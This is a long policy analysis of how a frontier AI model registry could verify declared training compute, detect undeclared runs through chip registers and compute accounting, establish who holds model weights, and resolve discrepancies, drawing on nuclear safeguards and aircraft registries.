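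| Internal logs, with hashes filed during training | "We inspected X's logs and found them consistent with 2 × 10^26 FLOP." | That X's files agree with each other and with the declaration |
| Records from an independent cloud provider | "X used between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP on this cluster, in a pattern typical of training." | The amount and type of computing, but not that it produced Y |
| Partial re-running | "We re-ran 60 random segments of Y's declared main training run, and all passed within the stated tolerance." | That the declared history probably leads to Y, apart from any reinforcement learning |
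| Signed hardware records (not yet proven at this scale) | "Signed readings from 50,000 listed chips are consistent with 2 × 10^26 FLOP." | The work done by those chips, as long as nobody tampered with them |

Y passed 60 checks, which would probably have found at least one false segment if 5% or more of the segments had been false. In the entry for partial re-running, the registrar should not describe this result as making Y's history "95% certain" to be true. The checks could easily have missed one or two false segments, so the registrar should also state whether it examined how the weights moved throughout the run.

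The registrar could combine some of these statements. A cloud provider's records support the compute figure and re-running supports the link to Y, so together they would cover most of what X declared. At present, the cloud provider's wording is probably the strongest a registrar could use for a frontier run, and only if X rents its chips from an independent company. If X owns its data centre, the registrar would have to use the wording for internal logs, unless the registrar's own inspectors had taken measurements there during the run.

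## Can a registrar know that no training run was left out?

Even a perfect check of a declared run cannot reveal another run that the developer left out. Suppose a registrar has certified all 30 entries in a registry. A foreign government finds one model from company X on the list and concludes that X has trained only one frontier model. If X has trained another in secret, the government is wrong even though all 30 entries are true. Certification may make the omission more harmful, since readers who see 30 certified entries are likely to assume the list is complete.

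Mauricio Baker and four co-authors explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why a search for missing runs should start with AI chips. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has too many other uses. A frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips for months, so the chips are easier to find and account for.

### Known and unknown data centres

Baker and colleagues wrote about treaties between rival states, but a national registrar has the same two goals. It aims to confirm that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and follow the rules, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring it. Undeclared work could take place in a data centre that inspectors know about or in one they don't, and each case needs different evidence.

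A developer with something to hide will choose whichever route inspectors are least likely to discover. If a registrar had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, its chance of catching such a developer would be about 20%, and better checks on declared runs would hardly change that. A developer might also split its undeclared work between known and hidden sites so that neither part looked large. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that matters overall.

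They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle meet both goals. The table gives them in order.

| Layer | Evidence from known data centres | Evidence about hidden chips | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | Chips refuse to run unapproved work | Attackers have often broken similar protections |
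| 2. Network taps | Devices log the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Inspectors trace chips from factory to disposal | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run some declared work | Sealed servers refuse to run unapproved work | Estimates are imprecise, and some methods are unsolved |
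| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false or missing declarations | Staff, builders and suppliers report secret sites | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| 5. Interviews | Answers conflict with declarations | Answers reveal unexplained work or purchases | People may lie successfully |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence of false declarations | Agencies look for secret sites | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

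Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", so that one could detect what another missed. This independence is weaker for hidden chips. They accept that chips that block unapproved work only help after someone has found the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and human sources. Replacing older chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

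Researchers are making progress on detecting undeclared training runs in known data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. This could expose an undeclared run inside the building, but the proposal does not address how to find undeclared chips elsewhere.

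The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could compare the declarations with what they knew of their own work, so an engineer who had spent six months on model Z would notice if it had no entry.

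A registrar could set up a version of this now, although its chance of success is hard to estimate. A developer could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research advances substantially.

### Adding up the work that chips have done

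In a known data centre, a registrar can look for missing runs by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* how this "compute accounting" lets a developer prove that it has not done something, such as an undeclared training run, by showing what its chips were doing instead.

In this design, a tamper-proof case holds each AI chip together with a simpler "guarantee processor". This processor issues signed receipts recording how many operations the chip contributed to each result, and confirms when the chip was idle. The developer combines the receipts to show that none of the work contributed to a run above the threshold, and that together they account for the data centre's full capacity. The registrar could learn only that no such run took place on these chips, without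 seeing the code, the data or the exact totals.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also mention an unsolved problem with counting, since a developer could bring in outside computation disguised as ordinary training data.

A registrar could attempt a rougher balance with records from the data centre:

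Unexplained compute = (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) − declared work

Suppose X has 100,000 H100s in one data centre. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. X's declarations cover 82% of that total, or 2.5 × 10^26. The remaining 5.5 × 10^25 is enough for an undeclared run more than five times the EU threshold, but not for one above New York's threshold of 10^26.

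This result depends heavily on the utilisation figure, as the table shows.

| Average utilisation | Compute available | Unexplained compute | Could it contain an undeclared run above a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes, above the EU's |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes, above the EU's and New York's |

X could close the gap by showing that its chips had averaged 33%. That average would not be unusual, because Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. They recommend assuming that developers use their chips efficiently, since otherwise a developer could hide a run by claiming that its chips had worked slowly. But if the assumed figure were 50%, an honest developer whose chips had averaged 40% would appear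 to have left out a frontier run. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, or using the pattern of power use to identify what the chips were doing.

The unexplained compute could also come from failed jobs, maintenance or small experiments that X had no duty to declare. It gives the registrar a reason to ask X for more records, but doesn't show that an undeclared run took place.

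A balance also gives a developer a reason to overstate a run's compute, because the excess can hide a second run on the same chips. If X declared 2 × 10^26 FLOP for model Y but had used only 1.5 × 10^26, the false entry would cover 5 × 10^25 FLOP of other work. Developers that want to stay below a threshold still have a reason to understate their compute, so registrars who balance compute have to check for figures that are too high as well as too low.

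They would also need far more information than New York's register or the EU's notices require, because a balance has to cover everything the chips did, including runs below the threshold and answers to customers' questions.

### What chip registers would add

The account for X's data centre covers only the chips in that data centre. If X controls other chips that the registrar doesn't know about, X could train a model on them and the account would still balance. To rule this out, the registrar also needs a list of who owns each AI chip and where it is.

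*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report by Petrie and colleagues, describes such a chip register. The register would list data centres and chip factories as well as chips. Inspectors would visit a random selection to check that owners still had their registered chips, that data centres contained no unregistered clusters, and that factories were not producing unregistered chips. For chips already in use, officials would take a census based on chipmakers' sales records.

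The census could probably cover most chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own the vast majority. But the companion report accepts that proving there are no secret government data centres would be very difficult, since a government might make companies under its control falsify their records. The report would also exempt consumer graphics cards, on the grounds that they are unlikely to support frontier training in large enough numbers.

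A census would take a lot of work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had identified the data centres for only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Most of the other chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. But even a register that covered 99% of the world's chips would leave out about 200,000, twice as many as X has in the example.

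Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem and that existing proposals don't address them enough. Satellite images reliably show the largest data centres, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might disclose them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, inspectors will have to search for smaller sites.

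New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If a register recorded every chip as it left the factory, inspectors would need to search for older chips only once. Smuggling complicates this, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes separate monitoring of the black market, including the chip repair trade.

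A hidden cluster could also matter even if it never completed a frontier run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a developer that does research on a small secret cluster, then uses the results in a larger run on monitored chips. The registrar might certify the larger run correctly without learning where its methods came from.

### What customer checks by cloud providers would add

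A chip register would show which chips a cloud provider owned, but not who had rented them. Several proposals would require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks already must. A provider would confirm who was renting a large cluster and who ultimately controlled that customer, and would report unusually large jobs to the registrar.

These reports could reveal a missing run. If a provider reported that X had rented 30,000 chips for four months and X had declared nothing for that period, the registrar could ask X what it had used them for. It could also add up X's use across several providers, none of which would know the total. Customer checks would not cover developers that own their chips, or foreign providers outside the registrar's reach.

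Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, and only two include customer checks.

### Are chip registers and customer checks required by law?

The United States came close to requiring both. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports on very large clusters. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office. The registration and transparency laws in New York, California and the EU place their duties on developers rather than cloud providers. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still treated customer checks as a proposal.

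Congress has concentrated on stopping chips from reaching China. The Chip Security Act would require ways of verifying the location of exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including audits at the customer's site and signals between a chip and a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

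In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate was likely to include the Act in its annual defence bill. Congress usually passes that bill in December, so the outcome may not be clear until the end of 2026. Even if the Act becomes law, it will mainly help officials locate exported chips, and an American registrar would still have no list of the chips inside the United States.

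The Senate has also voted to reward people who report chip smuggling. It passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* without opposition on 20 May 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2025), but Senator Warner's office (2026) said that the bill still needed House approval. The bill would not reward an engineer who reported an undeclared training run on legally purchased chips.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq and noticed in North Korea

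The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the problem of missing declarations for decades. Most countries have agreed to declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors verify the amounts. For each site, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and sent away 15 kg, it should have 105 kg. If inspectors measured 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg would be unaccounted for.

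Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a country might make a bomb. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error would be ten times that amount. A compute balance has the same weakness, since a small percentage error in a very large total can be big enough to hide a frontier run.

Iraq exposed a more serious weakness in inspections that cover only what a state declares. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared and found it all present. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research site they had been visiting, in buildings outside their routine inspections.

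In North Korea, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium by examining the material that had been declared. In its initial declaration in May 1992, the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. The chemistry of samples the IAEA took at the plant indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The declared plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same process. Inspectors could tell that the declaration was incomplete, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

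A developer might hide a run in a known data centre or on chips that the registrar has never heard of. The first case resembles North Korea's undeclared work, which passed through a declared plant and left traces there. An undeclared run in a known data centre might similarly leave a gap in the compute balance. The second resembles Iraq's enrichment programme, which did not depend on the material that inspectors were measuring, so measuring that material better would not have found it. Better accounting at known data centres would likewise not find a run on unknown chips.

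### What the IAEA will say about a country

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the standard text of a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare its nuclear material and much else, including its uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of sensitive equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain microscopic traces of undeclared work. Roughly 140 countries have brought the Protocol into force, but nobody can compel a country to join.

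The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For a country that has the usual inspection agreement but no Additional Protocol, it may conclude that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For a country that has both, it may conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It draws this broader conclusion only after it has evaluated the country's whole programme and found no indication that the country diverted declared material, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". The first evaluation can take years, and the IAEA reviews the conclusion annually.

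A finding of "no indication" is weaker than proof, and its value depends on how thoroughly inspectors have looked. Inspectors also rely on governments. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Someone has to record training as it happens, because a chip normally keeps no record of past calculations and a developer can copy the resulting weights onto a few storage drives. A registrar who began inspecting a data centre in March could count its chips but would have to rely on the developer's logs for anything earlier. By contrast, an inspector can still measure in March the plutonium that a country made in January, and the equipment may carry traces for years.

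The amount of compute that matters is also less stable than the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, while the physics of a bomb has not changed. Chips also have far more legitimate uses than separated plutonium, so inspectors who found a large unregistered cluster would learn much less about its owner's intentions.

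In other ways chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips individually, without the measurement errors that affect powders and liquids, and nearly all chips come from a few factories. A national registrar may also be able to enter a company's buildings and question its staff under ordinary law, whereas the IAEA needs a government's agreement. But the registrar would not have these powers abroad, where a developer can rent chips.

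A registrar that kept a chip register, accounted for the computing done at known data centres and investigated reports from staff could adopt wording like the IAEA's, such as "We found no indication of undeclared frontier training on chips registered in this country during 2026." Until it does all three, it should state beside the list that it has certified only the runs that developers declared.

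## Can a register show who holds a model?

Even if a registrar had certified exactly how company X trained model Y, it might not know who has Y now. The "owner" of Y could mean whoever owns X, whoever has legal rights in Y's weights, or whoever has a working copy of them. When X finishes training Y, all three may point to X. They no longer do once somebody buys X, X lets a cloud provider run Y, or a thief copies the weights. New York's renewal rule refers to "ownership of the frontier model" without specifying which meaning applies.

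### Who owns the company?

A company's share register is the usual evidence of who owns it. The register names the legal holder of each share, who may be a nominee holding it for someone else. English law forbids companies from noting such arrangements on the register. In the United States, one nominee, Cede & Co., is the registered holder of most shares in listed companies. A registrar could confirm that an entry matches the company's share register and still not know who profits from the company or controls it.

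Lists of beneficial owners are meant to name the people behind nominees, but they usually cover only stakes of a minimum size or more. New York's minimum is 5% for a private developer, so six allies with 4.9% each could hold 29.4% of X without appearing in its statement. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can also control a company while holding only a small stake. The information generally comes from the company, which may not know who is behind a foreign trust. An identity check would show that a named owner exists, but not that the owner is acting for himself.

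American officials also have little to compare such a list with, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government. A registrar could safely certify who the registered shareholders were on a given date, but it would mostly have to record declarations about the people behind them.

### Who has legal rights in the weights?

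Copyright protects the code that people write to train a model, but it may not cover the weights, which the training process produces. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent, and considers coverage unlikely because copyright requires a human author. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that no single intellectual property right covers an AI system. Copyright may cover its code, patents some of its methods, and trade secret law its weights. The French law firm Dreyfus reaches a similar view in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), and adds that a trained model does not qualify for the European right that protects databases. A registrar who certified that a company owned the copyright in a model would therefore be deciding a legal question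 that the courts have not settled.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It avoids the problem of authorship because ownership comes from a legal right to possess the information, whatever its origin, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But trade secrets are awkward to register, because several companies can lawfully hold the same one and protection can end if the secret becomes public. To certify Y as a trade secret, a registrar would have to judge X's security and its contracts with everyone who had access, and a leak the next day could make the certificate outdated.

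The registrar must also avoid publishing the secret. Mondaq's *Can you keep an AI secret* warns that material deposited with the US Copyright Office becomes a public record, so at least the deposited part is no longer secret. A model register should therefore identify the weights without collecting them.

What a holder may do with a model depends largely on contracts. A company might let a cloud provider run its model for the company's customers but forbid the provider to make further copies. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence" for weights. However, a contract binds only its parties, so it does not bind someone who downloads a leaked copy.

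Others may also have claims on Y. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether a model's weights are a copy of the works used to train it. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that the weights are a copy if the works can be recovered from them by any technical means, even when a filter stops the model from displaying those works. If courts accept this, a publisher might have a claim against a company that buys Y and copies it, even though X's paperwork was in order.

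A register could help buyers and lenders by showing whether a developer has already sold or pledged its rights to a model. American lenders already file public notices of their claims, but people search these notices by the borrower's name, and a notice may cover "all assets" without mentioning a particular model. A model register could list claims by model, as an international register does for aircraft.

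### What aircraft registers certify

An aircraft takes the nationality of the country that registers it. Under section 44103 of the U.S. Code (2014), an American registration certificate is conclusive evidence of that nationality for international purposes. It is not evidence of ownership in any legal proceeding where ownership is or may be in dispute.

An aircraft's registration certificate can be conclusive on nationality because registration creates that nationality, but ownership depends on sales and contracts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not make. Only an aircraft's owner may register it. Even so, under *Part 47—Aircraft Registration*, the FAA issues no certificate of ownership and does not endorse the ownership information on the registration certificate. Section 44110 of the U.S. Code would let the agency adopt a regulation to endorse that information.

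Lenders use the International Registry to find out whose claim comes first if an airline cannot pay. The registry was set up under the Cape Town *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*, which opened for signature in 2001. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by Aviareto, the company that runs the registry, 88 countries and other parties have joined both the Convention and its aircraft protocol. The registry identifies each airframe, engine or helicopter by its manufacturer, model and serial number.

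Suppose an airline borrows from one bank in January and from another in February, offering the same engine as security to both. The February lender registers on 1 March and the January lender on 3 March. Under the Convention, the February lender's claim takes priority because it was registered first. Anyone considering a third loan can search the registry for the engine and see both claims.

The registry does not vouch for either claim. Aviareto checks who is entitled to file for a company, using a form signed by a senior officer and, for a first-time administrator, a phone call. A registration needs both parties' written consent, but the registrar has no duty to ask whether they gave it. A claim registered without the airline's consent would be invalid but could still appear in a search. The search certificate must not indicate whether a creditor has acquired an interest or only intends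 to acquire one.

The Convention does treat the certificate as evidence of the date and time of registration, unless someone proves otherwise. It also makes the registrar liable for losses caused by the registrar's own mistakes or a system failure, and requires the registrar to carry insurance or a financial guarantee. The registrar is not liable for false information that it received and passed on unchanged. The registry therefore guarantees its own filing work but only records the underlying claim. It does this for $120 per registration and $27 per search.

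A model register could treat sales, licences and loans the same way. The registrar would certify when each claim arrived, and a new law would give priority to the earliest. Nobody would need to decide whether copyright covers weights, because the register would show who had first claim to whatever rights the original holder had.

The comparison weakens when a lender tries to collect, because repossessing an engine deprives the airline of it, but taking a copy of Y leaves every other copy working. X could also alter Y slightly and offer it to another lender as a new model. An aircraft engine keeps the same serial number, but a model register would need another way to recognise both exact and altered copies.

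### Identifying a copy of the weights

The register could identify exact copies by a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if even one weight does. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 1.2 terabytes. The widely used SHA-256 method reduces that file to a code of 64 characters, and nobody has found two different files with the same code. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so the hash stays valid however many questions Y answers.

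If an inspector finds a file in a data centre and its hash matches the one in Y's entry, the file is Y. If the hashes differ, the file could still be Y saved in another number format or trained for one more hour. The inspector also can't tell from a single file's hash who put the file there.

Anyone who has read the register can repeat Y's hash without having Y, so a registrar who wanted proof of possession would need a fresh calculation. It could work as follows:

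1. An inspector visits a data centre that has Y and generates 100 secret random numbers.
2. The inspector puts each number in turn at the front of the weights file, calculates the hash, and takes the list of results away.
3. Months later, the registrar sends X one of the numbers and asks for the matching hash.
4. If X answers correctly, it could reach a copy of Y that day, and the registrar crosses that number off the list.

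X could pass the number to someone else who has the file and send back that person's answer. The test therefore shows that X has access to a copy, but not where the copy is.

A model's hash can't show that a company has the only copy. Copying a file doesn't change its hash, so the hash is the same whether one copy exists or fifty. An inspector can watch the company delete a copy, but the company may have saved another elsewhere. To certify that no other copy existed, the registrar would have to search every storage device that might hold one, including those of thieves it didn't know about.

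In model signing, a developer hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes with its secret key. Anyone can then confirm whose key signed the files and that they haven't changed since, which helps customers avoid tampered downloads. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a standard tool for this in April 2025. A signature doesn't prove a right to the model, because a thief could replace X's signature with his own. But if X had filed its hash with the registrar first, the filing date would be strong evidence against the thief.

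### Linking an altered model to its source

Because even the smallest change to a model changes its hash, researchers have developed statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. The most accurate tests compare the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works because a neural network's internal units have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged, so similar units in two models trained from separate random starting weights would be expected to share positions only by chance. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units where they were. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether their positions agree more often than expected by chance.

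Zhu and colleagues developed a test that correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. One of the models had been further trained on 37.5% as much data as was used to train its source, Meta's Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2. Shuffling a model's units could defeat this test, so they built another that realigns the units first. The second test also separated related from unrelated models, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact probability of error.

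A registrar will often be able to query a suspect model but not inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. It gives two models the same random prompts, counts how often they choose the same next token, and checks whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent more than with unrelated models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models the test flagged were derived, and it found 80–90% of all derived models. If a registrar publicly named 100 models on this evidence, it might wrongly accuse five to ten developers. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to disguise a model's origin.

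Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a more serious problem with comparing outputs. Models trained separately on similar data sometimes behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. The paper's test instead looks for traces of the order of the original model's training data. A model retains more from recent examples than from early ones, and its descendants keep some of this pattern. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no trace of that order.

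They tested over 40 fine-tuned models, descended from open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of a pattern that strong arising by coincidence was around one in 100 million or less. The test needs the original order of the training data, which X would keep secret. But a registrar that re-ran parts of the training would have had X fix that order in advance, so X could not invent a convenient one after a dispute began.

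A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to respond to certain questions in an unusual way. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, can damage the fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that its planted fingerprint succeeded 72% of the time after one kind of pruning but less than 30% after three others, two of which removed only 5% of the weights. A weaker statistical signal survived. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses another problem, which is that people can falsely claim somebody else's model by choosing questions it already answers the way they want. Filing a hash of the questions and expected answers before releasing the model would make such claims harder.

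All these tests check whether one model was derived from another, which may be lawful. If W's model proves to be a version of Y, the registrar could certify the relationship but would need X's contracts to know whether W had permission. The experiments also used models much smaller than the largest frontier models, so the accuracy figures may not apply to those.

### Theft, distillation and open release

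A company whose model weights are copied still has them, so unlike the owner of a stolen aircraft, it may not notice the theft. The statement that the company has a working copy stays true, but the statement that only the company has one becomes false. The thief gains possession but no legal rights, so the entry for rights should not change. If the thief publishes the weights, however, the company may lose its trade secret protection, and the registrar would need to revise the rights entry too.

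A developer can distil Y by training a new model on Y's answers, without ever having Y's weights. Zhu and colleagues would classify the new model as independent of Y, because it started from different weights. The entry for who holds Y therefore stays the same. X might have a claim if its terms of service forbade this use, and the new model's entry could name Y as a source.

Proving distillation is difficult without an earlier version of the suspected model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, test whether a model assigns higher probability to a teacher's answers than its earlier version did. The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 small models they had distilled themselves. Without the earlier version for comparison, it mostly did worse than guessing. The method also needs the suspected model's token probabilities, and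 they tested it mainly on models with a single teacher.

A test should also avoid naming a teacher when the true one is missing from its list of candidates. The method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) detected distillation in 18 of 19 models trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, it identified none of the others as the teacher. A registrar could use such results to justify an investigation, but a frontier model that learned from several teachers would be a much harder case.

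If X releases Y's weights openly, anyone can download and run them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A list of holders would then be pointless, and the entry should instead give the release date and state that the weights are public. The hash becomes more useful, because anyone can use it to check that a download matches the official release. Open release also ends the secrecy that trade secret law depends on. X still has its licence, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that traditional open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, so their force is uncertain if weights have no copyright. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that licence terms do not physically prevent misuse.

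### What happens when somebody buys the developer?

Suppose company V buys all of company X's shares on 1 March 2027. On 10 March, X copies the current version of model Y to V's data centre and keeps its own copy. A cloud provider still has a version from the previous year, which some customers use.

| Fact in the register | Before the sale | After the sale | What the registrar could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
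| Who trained Y | X | X | The same as before |
| Who owns X | Founders and investors | V | V is the registered holder of X's shares |
| Who has legal rights in Y | X | X, unless it transfers them | When the parties filed any transfer or licence |
| Who has the current version | X | X and V | An inspector found matching files at both sites on a stated date |
| Who has the older version | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | An inspector found a file there matching the older version's hash |
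| Whether anyone else has a copy | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing |

V owns X, but X remains a separate company with its own rights and contracts, so V needs X's permission to run Y. X will presumably give it. If X later merged into V, X's rights would normally pass to V. The registrar could ask for official proof of the merger, as Aviareto does before it combines two companies' accounts. In New York, X would have to renew its disclosure statement because V is a new shareholder, whether or not officials thought that Y had changed owner.

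The older version needs its own hash, since any later training will have changed the weights. A registrar could link the two versions through X's training records or with a test like that of Zhu and colleagues. The entry should also distinguish storing a model from being able to use it. If X encrypted the files and kept the key, the cloud provider might store them without being able to read them. The provider might also have to delete its copy if its contract ended when X was sold. The registrar could confirm that the files were gone from the servers it inspected, but it would have to take the provider's word about any backups.

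V could have bought the rights in Y instead of buying X, and X's shareholders would then stay the same. X would probably promise to delete every copy it had. The registrar could certify that V had filed the transfer and received a file with the right hash, but it could only record X's promise.

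## What should happen when an entry and the facts disagree?

Sooner or later, a registrar will receive evidence that an entry is wrong. An inspector might find a copy of a model that its seller had promised to delete, or a cloud provider's records might not match a declared compute figure. The registrar then has to find out why the entry and the evidence differ, decide what readers should see in the meantime, and correct the entry without harming people who had relied on it.

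Suppose a registry requires an entry for every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and the law adds safety duties above 10^26. Company X declares 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model, M. Its cloud provider's records show that X used 35,000 H100 chips for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a third more than X declared and above the threshold for the extra duties.

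### Five explanations for one gap

At 40% utilisation, the chips performed about 1.2 × 10^24 operations a day, or 9.0 × 10^25 over 75 days, which is the figure X declared. X may have lied to avoid the duties, but the missing 25 days could have several other causes, and the provider's estimate could also be wrong.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it | Suitable response |
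|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An employee left the last 25 days out of the calculation | Complete logs, which X hands over promptly | Correct the figure, with no penalty if X helps to put it right |
| Outdated entry | X filed the right total on day 75, then trained for 25 more days | A filing date that matches the logs | Add the new figure and its date, and penalise X only if the update was late |
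| Dispute over definitions | X spent a quarter of the compute on generating private training data, and left it out | A calculation that shows this work and X's reason for excluding it | Decide whether such work counts, then apply the answer to every developer |
| False statement | X knew the full total and filed a lower one | Internal messages or an engineer's account | Correct the figure, penalise X and check its other entries |
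| Error in the provider's estimate | The chips averaged 30% utilisation, not 40% | Measurements from the chips | Confirm X's figure and close the case |

The registrar can't distinguish these cases by comparing the two totals. X could also pass off a lie as a mistake or a disagreement about definitions. If X had filed a note with its declaration saying it had left out synthetic data, the registrar would have good reason to believe X was relying on a definition. A note written after the registrar's first question would be much less convincing.

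### Who should report a discrepancy?

A cloud provider is well placed to notice that X's figure is too low, but only if it can see the figure. Hadfield, McKernon and their colleagues would keep entries confidential, so under their scheme the registrar would have to collect the provider's records and compare them with the figure. Publishing the figure would let others help check it, but it would also show X's competitors how much X spends on training.

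Other people would notice different things. An auditor can see X's files but usually depends on X for its fee. An engineer may know why the figure is low, which billing records can't show. A rival may understand the numbers well, but would benefit from an investigation of X even if the accusation were wrong. Outside researchers' estimates are usually too rough to reveal a gap of this size.

The registrar could simply invite reports, or the law could oblige certain businesses to make them. Company registers offer a model for the second approach. Under the EU's Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, banks and other regulated businesses must tell the registrar if what they learn about a company's beneficial owners differs from the register. Britain introduced the duty in January 2020, and it also covers credit reference agencies, according to Companies House's *New service will make it easier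 and faster to report PSC discrepancies* (2021). ("PSC" means a person with significant control, the British term for a beneficial owner on this register.)

The duty adds fairly little work because a bank already has to find out who owns its customers. A cloud provider is in a similar position, as it needs records of chips and hours for billing. Vistra's *5th MLD, beneficial owners and Companies House discrepancies reporting* explains that under the 2020 rules a business had to report discrepancies as soon as reasonably possible and could not save them up to send together. Companies House would then ask the company to comment and resolve the matter.

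If businesses report every difference, officials may have to read thousands of reports about misspelt names. Britain changed its rules in April 2023 to deal with this. The earlier duty applied when a business took on a new customer (HSF Kramer, *Changes to discrepancy reporting requirements*, 2023). The duty now continues throughout the relationship but covers only "material" discrepancies. These must be of a listed kind, such as a missing owner, and the business must have reasonable grounds to think that the discrepancy could be linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, or could conceal details of the customer's business.

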